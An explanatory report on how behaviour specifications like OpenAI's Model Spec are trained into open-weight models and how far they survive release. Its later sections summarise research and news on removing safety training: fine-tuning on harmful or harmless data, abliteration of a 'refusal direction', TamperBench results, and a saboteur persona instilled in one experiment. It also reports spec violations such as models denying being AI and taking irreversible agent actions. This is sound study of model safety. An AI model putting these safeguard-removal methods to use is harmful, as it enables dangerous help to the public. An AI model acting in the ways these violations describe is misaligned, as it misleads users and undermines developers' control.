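# What a behaviour specification can accomplish for openly released model weights

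## What a developer loses control of when weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and change it. A behaviour specification is a document that describes how a developer's models should behave, including which requests they should help with, which they should refuse, and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both companies run their main models on computers they control, so they can also use filters, monitoring and bans to enforce their specifications. A developer that publishes weights loses these controls over every copy. The specification's effect then depends on how training shaped the weights, the legal terms attached to them, and the people who run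 them.

### Weights, safety training and refusals

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers and a short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The larger of the two open models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion of these numbers, in a file of about 61 gibibytes. It runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time to train the larger model, but copying it takes only as long as downloading the file.

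In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, using trillions of words and word fragments. The model picks up most of its knowledge at this stage. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge to answer questions, follow instructions and use tools. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

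When asked how to build a bomb, a safety-trained model refuses because training has made a refusal a more likely output than the instructions. The released file contains no separate mechanism that blocks the answer. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and those weights still hold most of whatever it learned about explosives in pretraining.

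Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A company might fine-tune a general model to draft legal documents or take medical notes. The same technique can remove a model's refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make removing them laborious.

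Open weights are one point on a scale of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to downloadable weights and finally to weights published with their data and code. Few developers publish all of these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open source". The download is the important step for control, because someone who has the weights can run the model without sending requests to the developer's computers, which even a customer who fine-tunes a model through an API must do.

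### The points at which a hosting developer can act

| Control point | While the developer hosts the model | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer decides what the model learns and refuses | The result persists until someone alters the weights |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) | The developer writes it, or limits what customers may write | Whoever runs the model writes it |
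| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks harmful requests and answers | They work only if the person running the model installs them |
| Monitoring | The developer can search traffic for signs of abuse | The developer sees no self-hosted use |
| Account closure | The developer can shut out a customer | There is no account to close |
| Updates and withdrawal | The developer can change or pull the model for everyone at once | Old copies keep working, and updates are optional |

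The last row is the hardest to make up for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch. A platform can also take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person can still find a saved or re-uploaded copy.

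The developer also loses control of filters, which are programs that run alongside the model, so whoever controls the computer can leave them out. OpenAI warns in its model card that businesses will in some contexts need to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products. A person running the model at home can also skip the labels or watermarks that a hosting company can add to all the text and images its model produces.

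After releasing weights, a developer keeps a little of its ability to monitor how they are used. OpenAI does not receive what people send to self-hosted gpt-oss models, but it offers a form for reporting content that violates its policies. If the model is running on a private machine, a report can inform OpenAI of the violation, but OpenAI has no user account to suspend. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest indirect substitutes, such as watching for abuse of comparable hosted models and tracking the altered versions that people post in public. They acknowledge that these methods do not fully replace direct monitoring. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open weights.

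A developer also loses control of the system prompt, which changes the effect of training even when the training is intact. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to prioritize system messages, then messages from the developer building an application, then the user's messages. On a hosted service, this order protects the company's rules because the company controls the system message, but on a downloaded copy, whoever runs the model controls it.

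Safety training and filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data both still apply after release, because both work through the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that only safety training does, which is slightly too narrow, since their own framework rates data filtering as a more durable defence. Among the control points in the table, training is the only one that remains in effect once the model is downloaded.

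Developers don't fully control hosted models either. Users find prompts that get around refusals, and customers have used fine-tuning APIs to override safeguards. But a developer that hosts its model can respond when it learns of such a trick.

### Specification, acceptable use policy and licence

Three kinds of document are relevant to a released model, and each is written for different readers. The specification is for the staff who train the model and, through training, for the model itself. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) calls it "a document which defines how we want our AI models to behave". OpenAI writes in the Model Spec that it trains its models towards these principles but that the models in use do not yet fully reflect them, so the document describes a target even for models on the company's own servers.

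An acceptable use policy tells users what they may not do with a model. OpenAI's general usage policies cover its API and ChatGPT, but it doesn't serve the gpt-oss models through either. Those models have a separate policy, and the *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long. In the first, OpenAI says it hopes people will use the tools safely, responsibly and democratically. The second contains the only obligation: "you agree to comply with all applicable law".

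A licence gives legal permission to copy, change and redistribute the weights, and any conditions it sets apply to everyone who does so. The gpt-oss models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows all three, including for profit. Other licences carry conditions unrelated to how a model behaves. For example, Meta's Llama licence requires services with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a paid licence, according to VentureBeat.

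Because these documents have different audiences, they can conflict even if each is well drafted. For example, OpenAI's safety policies may require the gpt-oss models to refuse a lawful request, which they do by default. A user who wants the answer may fine-tune the model to remove the refusal, since the licence permits modification and OpenAI confirms that fine-tuning is allowed. If the user then stays within the law, the usage policy does not restrict them either. The specification has failed for that copy, although on the face of the terms nobody has breached anything.

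A usage policy can also prohibit uses that the model does not refuse. It might ban unlicensed legal advice, for example, while the model, which cannot check anyone's credentials, still answers legal questions. Enforcing the ban depends on someone discovering violations and having the means to act, which is difficult once people run the model on private machines.

### Who runs the weights

How much any of this matters depends on what people do with the file. Four groups recur throughout the subject.

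Some people run the model unchanged. They get whatever defaults the developer trained in, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Other deployers adapt the model with care, such as a firm that fine-tunes it for customer service, tests the result and adds filters. Reading a published specification can help these deployers see what behaviour the developer was aiming for and what they might want to preserve.

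Other people weaken the model by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can erode a model's refusals. A deployer who does this may have no objection to the developer's rules and not know that the product has stopped following them.

Finally, some people remove the safeguards on purpose, for example by editing out a model's tendency to refuse. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of these "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

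This division sorts actors by intention and care. Tse and colleagues instead sort them by resources, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with as much money and expertise as a developer. Their scheme helps show how one group can supply another. Altering the largest models takes serious computing power and skill, but once one capable team has posted a version with the safeguards removed, people with no technical ability can run it as it is. Nobody knows how many people belong to each group, because there is no central record of the use of open weights.

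### Do capable open models make a specification irrelevant?

In February 2025, when OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec, Michael Roe remarked that most of the document had been "overtaken by events" because open models now told everyone whatever they asked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, flatly disagreed. He thought people were exaggerating how close open models had come to closed ones. He also thought a developer would need a specification even if open models caught up completely, because it would still want its model to perform well for users, be safe to use and build on, and cause no harm.

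On the first point, the record since then mostly supports Mowshowitz, although the gap is only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by taking an open model's score on a combined index of capability and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model behind much of the excitement in early 2025, was 130 days behind at its release. These figures compare only public models, and the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

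Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that in October open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest of them. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret. The secret tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have not seen.

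Open models do lag closed ones by three to ten months, but a lag that short supports much of Roe's argument. An ability that a closed developer surrounds with filters and monitoring this winter will probably be available without either by next autumn. The abilities already available are not trivial either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

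Mowshowitz's second argument does not depend on the size of the gap. He made it about OpenAI's hosted models, where the company can enforce what it writes, so it needs some adjustment for weights that anyone can download. People who run a model unchanged, and deployers who adapt it with care, generally want good performance and safe use for themselves, so trained-in defaults can work for them without enforcement. Preventing harm is harder. Someone who has weakened a model's safeguards by accident would probably accept help in noticing and repairing the damage, but someone who has removed them on purpose would not. Roe's description is accurate for that second person unless the developer can make the safeguards hard to remove or keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

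## How a behaviour specification is trained into a model's defaults

To train a behaviour specification into a model's weights, the developer has to produce many examples of the described behaviour, find a way to score answers against the specification, and adjust the weights until the model behaves that way without seeing the specification. The model's defaults are then what it does unless told otherwise.

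### From a clause to a training signal

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause from OpenAI's Model Spec on refusals, which should usually be one sentence long, with a brief apology and a brief statement that the model can't help, and should never be preachy. To train on such a clause, a developer can collect requests that the model ought to refuse and have the model write several answers to each. A person or another model then grades the answers against the clause, scoring a one-sentence refusal above a lecture. Training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely, and after enough examples the model tends to refuse briefly even when the request is new.

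Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in a December 2022 paper. Its main innovation was to have the model do much of the grading itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on safety, describes two phases. In the first, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Those choices supply the scores for reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. The constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 had 58 principles in about 1,200 words.

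Deliberative alignment (Guan et al., 2024) is OpenAI's method for training models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first gives a model a request and the relevant policy text, and the model writes reasoning that applies the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps those that score well. It then deletes the policy text from the requests and trains the model on what is left, so the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it without being shown the text. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which a grader that can read the policy scores the model's new answers.

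Both methods train the model to behave as the text describes when the text is absent, but the text itself can also end up in the weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Richard Weiss extracted a document about Claude's character from Claude Opus 4.5. The document was about 14,000 tokens (words and word fragments) long, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic and that the company had used it in training.

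When a specification is unclear or contradicts itself, whoever grades the training answers has to choose an interpretation, and the model learns that interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries that force a trade-off between principles in model specifications, and found thousands of cases in which the text contradicted itself or allowed more than one reading. Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs* questions constitutional AI more broadly, because outsiders can't tell whether a model's final behaviour matches the principles that went into its training data. Anthropic also combines the method with human feedback and other techniques, so even good behaviour can't be confidently credited to the constitution.

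### Experiments on open models

Open-weight models let outsiders run the whole process. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) applied a variant of constitutional AI to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). They wrote 11 constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements describing a persona, such as a sarcastic assistant or one devoted to human flourishing.

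A larger open model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given a constitution and answered prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. The team then used direct preference optimization to make the small model more likely to give answers like the larger model's and less likely to give answers like its own. Finally, the small model generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team trained it on those as well.

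Training different models on the same constitution made their defaults more similar. Researchers ranked about 150 traits by how readily each of three models adopted them. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on a constitution for a loving persona. The new defaults also held up better than a persona set by a system prompt when users told the model to stop role-playing and be its real self.

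In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. A classifier then guessed the persona from the second reply. For Llama, the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 after the first stage of training and 0.95 after both, so the self-written material made the character more persistent.

These experiments show that a page of text can change a model's manner at modest cost, but they are weaker evidence about its rules. The original Llama already declined to tell a user where to buy steroids, and the retrained versions declined too, each in its own tone. The models were also small, other models did most of the judging, and the attacks used prompts, not further training. One of the 11 constitutions described a saboteur who gives subtly harmful advice, and the procedure instilled that persona too. Maiya and colleagues started from finished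 models that other companies had released, so anyone who has the weights can write a different constitution and train it into the model over the developer's.

A newer approach introduces the specification earlier in training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers start from a short text describing a fact, rule or motivation and generate documents about it for different audiences and in different formats. They train base models, which have been through pretraining but can't yet hold a conversation, on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of these documents. The models are two Gemma 3 models and GLM-4.5-Air, all with open weights. The researchers then teach them to follow instructions and perform the task that should bring out the motivation. Researchers doing such work hope that a model that has absorbed the reasons for a rule will apply it in situations that the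 example conversations never covered.

### What OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow

The gpt-oss models are the clearest example of open-weight models trained to follow a published specification. In *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI says that post-training aimed to align the models with the Model Spec, using a process similar to the one for o4-mini, a hosted reasoning model. The model card says that OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse a wide range of content, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and rank instructions by who gave them.

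Much of this training worked about as well for gpt-oss as for o4-mini, OpenAI's hosted model. On OpenAI's standard test of requests for disallowed content, both gpt-oss models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini, and they tended to do significantly better on a harder set modelled on real conversations. The smaller model did worse than o4-mini on violent and illicit requests in the harder set. All three resisted known jailbreaks roughly equally well. Someone who downloads gpt-oss and doesn't modify it therefore gets refusals about as good as o4-mini's.

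Someone who downloads gpt-oss also gets refusal behaviour fixed at the time of release. When OpenAI released the models on August 5, 2025, the current Model Spec was the April 11 version. OpenAI published three more versions before the end of the year. The October version expanded the guidance on users with delusions or mania and added a section on respecting people's real-world relationships, and the December version introduced principles for users under 18. Copies of gpt-oss downloaded in August predate all three versions.

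### Instruction ranking when one person writes every message

The April Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority to settle which one the model should follow when two conflict. gpt-oss ranks the model's own earlier output below system, developer and user messages, and the output of tools such as a web browser below that. OpenAI trained the models to follow the higher-ranked message, using examples in which the messages conflict.

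| Source of instructions | OpenAI's hosted models | gpt-oss run by a hosting company | gpt-oss on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules learned in training | OpenAI | OpenAI, until someone alters the weights | OpenAI, until someone alters the weights |
| System message | OpenAI | The hosting company | The person running it |
| Developer message | The application's developer | The application's developer | The person running it |
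| User message | The user | The user | The person running it |

The ranking is still useful to a hosting company. If the company forbids gambling advice in the system message, the model should disregard a contrary instruction from an application's developer. A developer who builds a homework helper can likewise tell it to avoid other subjects, and pupils should find it hard to persuade the model otherwise. OpenAI presents this as a way for hosts and developers to control guardrails at their respective levels. The ranking protects them from the people below them in the order, while OpenAI itself has no message in the conversation.

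Someone running the model on a private machine has no lower-ranked users to restrain, so the only remaining conflict is between what that person writes and what OpenAI trained into the model. The model can't check who is speaking, because it identifies roles from markers in the text that the software on that machine inserts. More recent versions of the Model Spec separate root-level rules, which no message may override, from system-level rules, which a system message may change. In a downloaded model, a root-level rule holds only as well as the model was trained to follow it.

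OpenAI's published ranking tests don't measure that strength. They set a system or developer message against a user message, for example by having the user try to extract a password that the system message tells the model to protect. Even on these tests, both gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini, and OpenAI did not know why. It warned that developers may be less able to block jailbreaks through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini, but noted that they can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they meet.

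### Measuring adherence clause by clause

Ahmed and colleagues, whose study supplied the refusal clause above, tested 16 models against three documents: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022. They split the documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to generate 20 test prompts for each. A judge model then classified each answer as compliant or non-compliant.

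Their main measure is whether a company's model satisfies the company's own document, as judged by the company's own model. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Google's low score may be unfair, since Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it's unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

Poorly drafted clauses caused some of the failures. Under one OpenAI clause, models should try to prevent imminent harm but also stick to disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges marked them down for explaining how to perform CPR. A low score on such a clause doesn't mean that a model is dangerous, and a developer who trained hard to raise that score could make its model worse in an emergency.

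Six of the 16 models had open weights: DeepSeek-V3, three Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta. Their developers had no specifications of their own, so Ahmed and colleagues tested the models against other companies' specifications. A Llama model's violation of an OpenAI clause is therefore not evidence that Meta failed to train the behaviour it intended.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) puts models under more pressure. The researchers broke Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and the Model Spec into 197, and tested seven models against each specification. An automated auditor called Petri held long adversarial conversations with the models, and a separate search looked for simple failures that show up in a single exchange. The researchers checked each suspected violation against the specification before counting it.

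The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. The rate on the Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 out of 10 to 7. The remaining failures included models denying that they were AI when a customer's persona called for it, taking irreversible actions as agents, and making up precise-looking statistics.

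The improvement is large, but the researchers can't say how much of it comes from training on the specifications. Better general training or models recognising that they were being tested could also have produced it. The older models may also have finished training before their developers wrote some of the clauses. There is even less evidence for open-weight models, as the paper's abstract names only Claude and GPT models and gives no rate for an open-weight one. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss covers refusals, jailbreaks, instruction ranking, factual errors and bias, but it is not the clause-by-clause report that Chan wants developers to publish.

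### Which open-weight developers publish a specification

Very few developers of open-weight models publish a detailed behaviour specification. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found none for Meta's Llama, DeepSeek R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max is a hosted model, but Alibaba also releases open ones. By the institute's next review, with evidence up to June 3, 2026, the developers had moved on to new models, and it found no detailed specification for DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 or Mistral Large 3. Meta had none for its new model, Muse Spark, but had committed to publishing one for its frontier systems, followed by results on how well they adhere to it.

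Thinking Machines, an American company that released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026, seems to have an unpublished behaviour specification. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that Scale AI, an outside tester, probed Inkling for violations of "our model spec". Neither that post nor the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the text, and the company does not appear to have published it elsewhere, so readers cannot tell what counted as a violation.

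OpenAI is therefore the exception among these companies, because it has released open weights alongside a public account of what it trained them to do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the five open-weight developers it scored were more transparent on average than the eight closed ones, although Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. But publishing weights doesn't reveal what the developer intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued when the first Model Spec came out that it would help people tell a bug from a decision. When a Qwen or DeepSeek model refuses a harmless question or answers a dangerous one, outsiders usually have no document to show which it was.

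### How many people keep the defaults

The case for putting effort into defaults rests partly on the claim that many users never change them. This claim is plausible, but nobody can check it directly because there is no central record of use. Download figures don't help, since a single download may serve a million people or sit unused. Counts of the altered versions posted on Hugging Face don't show how many people run each one.

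Thinking Machines says the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory and the full version 2 terabytes. Home computers have far less, so most people who use a model of this size probably reach it through a hosting company or an application and can't alter the weights. A fairly small number of hosts and deployers then decide whether to keep or change the defaults. With a small model, one person with a good laptop can replace the weights file.

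People who keep the weights unchanged get very different behaviour depending on the developer. The Inkling card includes results from FORTRESS, a safety test that uses adversarially worded requests for dangerous help, where a higher score means safer answers. Among the open-weight models, Inkling scored 78.0%, Kimi K2.6 65.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.2%, lower than Inkling. The differences only show up under harder questioning, since all nine models in the comparison scored at least 98% on StrongREJECT, an older test built on known jailbreaks.

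A deployer can also change much of a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A system prompt can give the model a new persona or switch off any default that the specification leaves adjustable. So even an exact count of copies with unmodified weights would overstate how many people encounter the behaviour the developer specified.

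## How fine-tuning and weight editing undo safety training

A system prompt changes a model's behaviour in one deployment, and deleting the prompt restores the trained defaults. A change to the weights lasts and is present in every copy of the altered file. People can change the weights by fine-tuning the model on new examples or by editing them directly, as in abliteration. Either method can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its ability intact, and fine-tuning can do so even when nobody intends it.

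### Why a small change is enough

Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so someone who wants a forbidden answer only has to make an answer more likely than a refusal. That takes far less training than the model needed to learn the information.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gathers several explanations for why so little fine-tuning can undo safety training. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A refusal usually opens with an apology and the rest follows from it, so a model that no longer opens that way tends to answer. Another is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights. A third, called "elasticity", is that a model has learned from vastly more pretraining data than safety data, so further training tends to pull it back towards its earlier behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety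 training as forgetting, in which a network loses some of its ability at an old task when it learns a new one. These explanations are compatible, and none requires the new training data to be harmful.

In 2023, two groups of researchers showed that inexpensive fine-tuning could undo safety training, as Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, recounts in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). Xiangyu Qi and colleagues stripped the safety behaviour from a commercial model, still hosted by its developer, with ten harmful examples and a few dollars of paid fine-tuning. They also found that training on harmless data weakened safety. Simon Lermen and colleagues then cut the refusal rate of Llama 2 70B, a large open model for its time, to roughly 1%, using one graphics card and less than $200.

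In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals could be removed without fine-tuning. While a model processes a request, it represents its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Arditi's team found that refusal in open chat models depends on a single "direction", roughly one pattern in those numbers. If someone edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce the pattern, it largely stops refusing. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, describes this edit as the standard way to make the popular "uncensored" models.

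### TamperBench

The early studies used different models, attacks and tests, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (weights) and came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Some were base models and others had been post-trained. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had tried to harden against tampering.

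Two of the nine treatments trained the model on harmless data to simulate undoing its safety training by accident. Six trained it on harmful data. The last perturbed the model's activations while it ran and left its weights unchanged.

An AI judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. For each model and attack, the researchers ran a search of 40 trials and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They set this limit because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason is of little use to an attacker.

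Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90, so choosing a different model of that size would have made almost no difference. The hardened versions mostly did no better, apart from one that had lost much of its general ability. The strongest attack, which fine-tunes a model to give in to jailbreaks, averaged 0.84 across the models, so attackers gain little by using it instead of plain fine-tuning on harmful examples, which averaged 0.82.

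Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with post-trained ones. They rescored the answers with a second judge, a smaller model trained for the purpose, whose scores were lower overall but showed the same pattern. The table gives the second judge's average scores after malicious tampering. A lower score means the model resisted the tampering better.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
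|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The post-trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters held up best against tampering, along with the smallest Llama base model. This is weak evidence that their safety training was tougher. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than their base versions, but they also gave poorer answers when they complied. Base and post-trained Llama models refused at similar rates, and the post-trained ones scored as more harmful because their answers were better. Some of the apparent resistance is therefore a lack of skill, and the post-training that makes a Llama model useful to ordinary users also makes it more useful to someone who has removed its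 refusals.

How much general ability a model loses depends on how careful the attacker is. When the researchers removed their limit on this loss and looked only for the result that seemed most harmful, Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. With the limit in place, they still found a damaging attack on every model. An attacker who tests the altered model, and tries again if it has lost too much ability, can expect to keep at least nine-tenths of its original score.

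The main experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In preliminary tests on larger models, fine-tuning on harmful examples brought Qwen3 32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared earlier and later releases from several families and found that the later ones were not uniformly harder to strip of safety training.

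### Losing refusals by accident

A deployer who fine-tunes a model in good faith can weaken its refusals, though usually by less than an attacker would. In TamperBench, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after training on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The researchers kept the most harmful result from each search, so the 0.35 is closer to a bad case of accidental damage than to a typical one.

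Much of the other evidence comes from medicine, where deployers have reason to adapt a general model. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions. Afterwards, 33% to 38% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the test. That rate includes any harmful requests the model would have answered before the training, so it doesn't show how much the training changed it.

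In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, Qwen3 8B scored 5.60 for safety and a medical model built from it scored 4.50. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the score started higher and dropped more, from 6.40 to 4.85.

A hospital needs a model to make unbiased judgements as well as refuse harmful requests. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), researchers gave models pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details. A medically trained version of Qwen3 8B gave biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 6 of 40 for the original. With so few pairs, that gap could be due to chance, but the medical version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

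Some adapted models are safer than the originals. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. UltraMedical became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The researchers concluded that developers can add medical skill without losing safety, but only if they design for it.

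Harmless training examples do more damage to a model's safety training when the model processes them in much the same way as harmful ones, according to earlier work described in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). A deployer can't find these examples by screening the data for dangerous text, because they contain none. The practical remedy is to test the fine-tuned model on requests it should refuse, including ones unrelated to the new task.

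Further training is common enough for this to matter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models made by fine-tuning another model on examples, and a further 16% to models made by continued pretraining. These figures cover far more than chatbots, and nobody has measured how many of the models lost their refusals during that training.

### Removing refusals on purpose

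People who set out to remove a model's refusals usually remove nearly all of them. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports a test in which Alice, an AI security company, abliterated six models and gave each 110 harmful prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, malware and phishing. The original models consistently refused, while the edited ones complied with 96% to 100% of the prompts. A Nemotron model went from refusing every prompt to answering every prompt. Orr concludes that the strength of the original safety training seems to make no difference.

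Models posted online with their safety training removed are less consistent. Tech Against Terrorism included two of them in a test of 27 models, and according to CTC Sentinel, those two complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 modified models on requests such as election disinformation and help with crime. They complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), while unmodified models complied with 19.2%.

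These percentages measure how often a model complies, and its answers may still be wrong. A model that always refuses is also the wrong baseline, since only 57% of responses across all 27 models in the Tech Against Terrorism test were full refusals. When the testers changed the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42% without any change to the weights. Stripping out a model's safety training permanently removes the need to find the right pretext.

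Removing safety training also takes very little effort now. In a May 2026 report, which also appeared as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. Google told the newspaper that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

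### What else changes when refusals go

A behaviour specification covers much more than refusals, including honesty, tone, and sound judgement about other people's interests. If abliteration removed only the refusals, as people who publish abliterated models often promise, most of the specification would survive.

Fafuła tested abliteration for side effects on a task unrelated to refusal. He gave identical briefings on 60 Warsaw stocks to the original and abliterated versions of two open models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Each version predicted whether each stock would rise or fall in each of 18 successive weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions across all versions. The originals never refused, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of the edit.

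Both abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals but no better at picking stocks. The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Each model also had to write a sentence arguing against its own decision, and the edited versions used fewer words expressing uncertainty in those sentences. For Qwen, the rate fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words. Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly after the edit, while Qwen's rose.

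The optimism result is firmer because Fafuła registered that prediction in advance, whereas the list of uncertainty words was compiled after the experiment. One uploader made both edited models, so other people's edits might have different effects. Even so, a company that uses a stripped model as an agent may get different decisions without noticing, since nothing in the task would prompt a refusal.

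The evidence on tone is thinner. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told the American broadcaster NPR that some abliterated models responded to a bomb plot with a "bubbly persona" and praised the idea. Hunter found the encouragement more worrying than the information, particularly when the user has no other social contact. A plausible explanation is that the models' original training to be warm and supportive survived the edit and, without refusals, they responded that way to everything. If so, part of the specification still affects how the models behave, but in situations it was never meant for.

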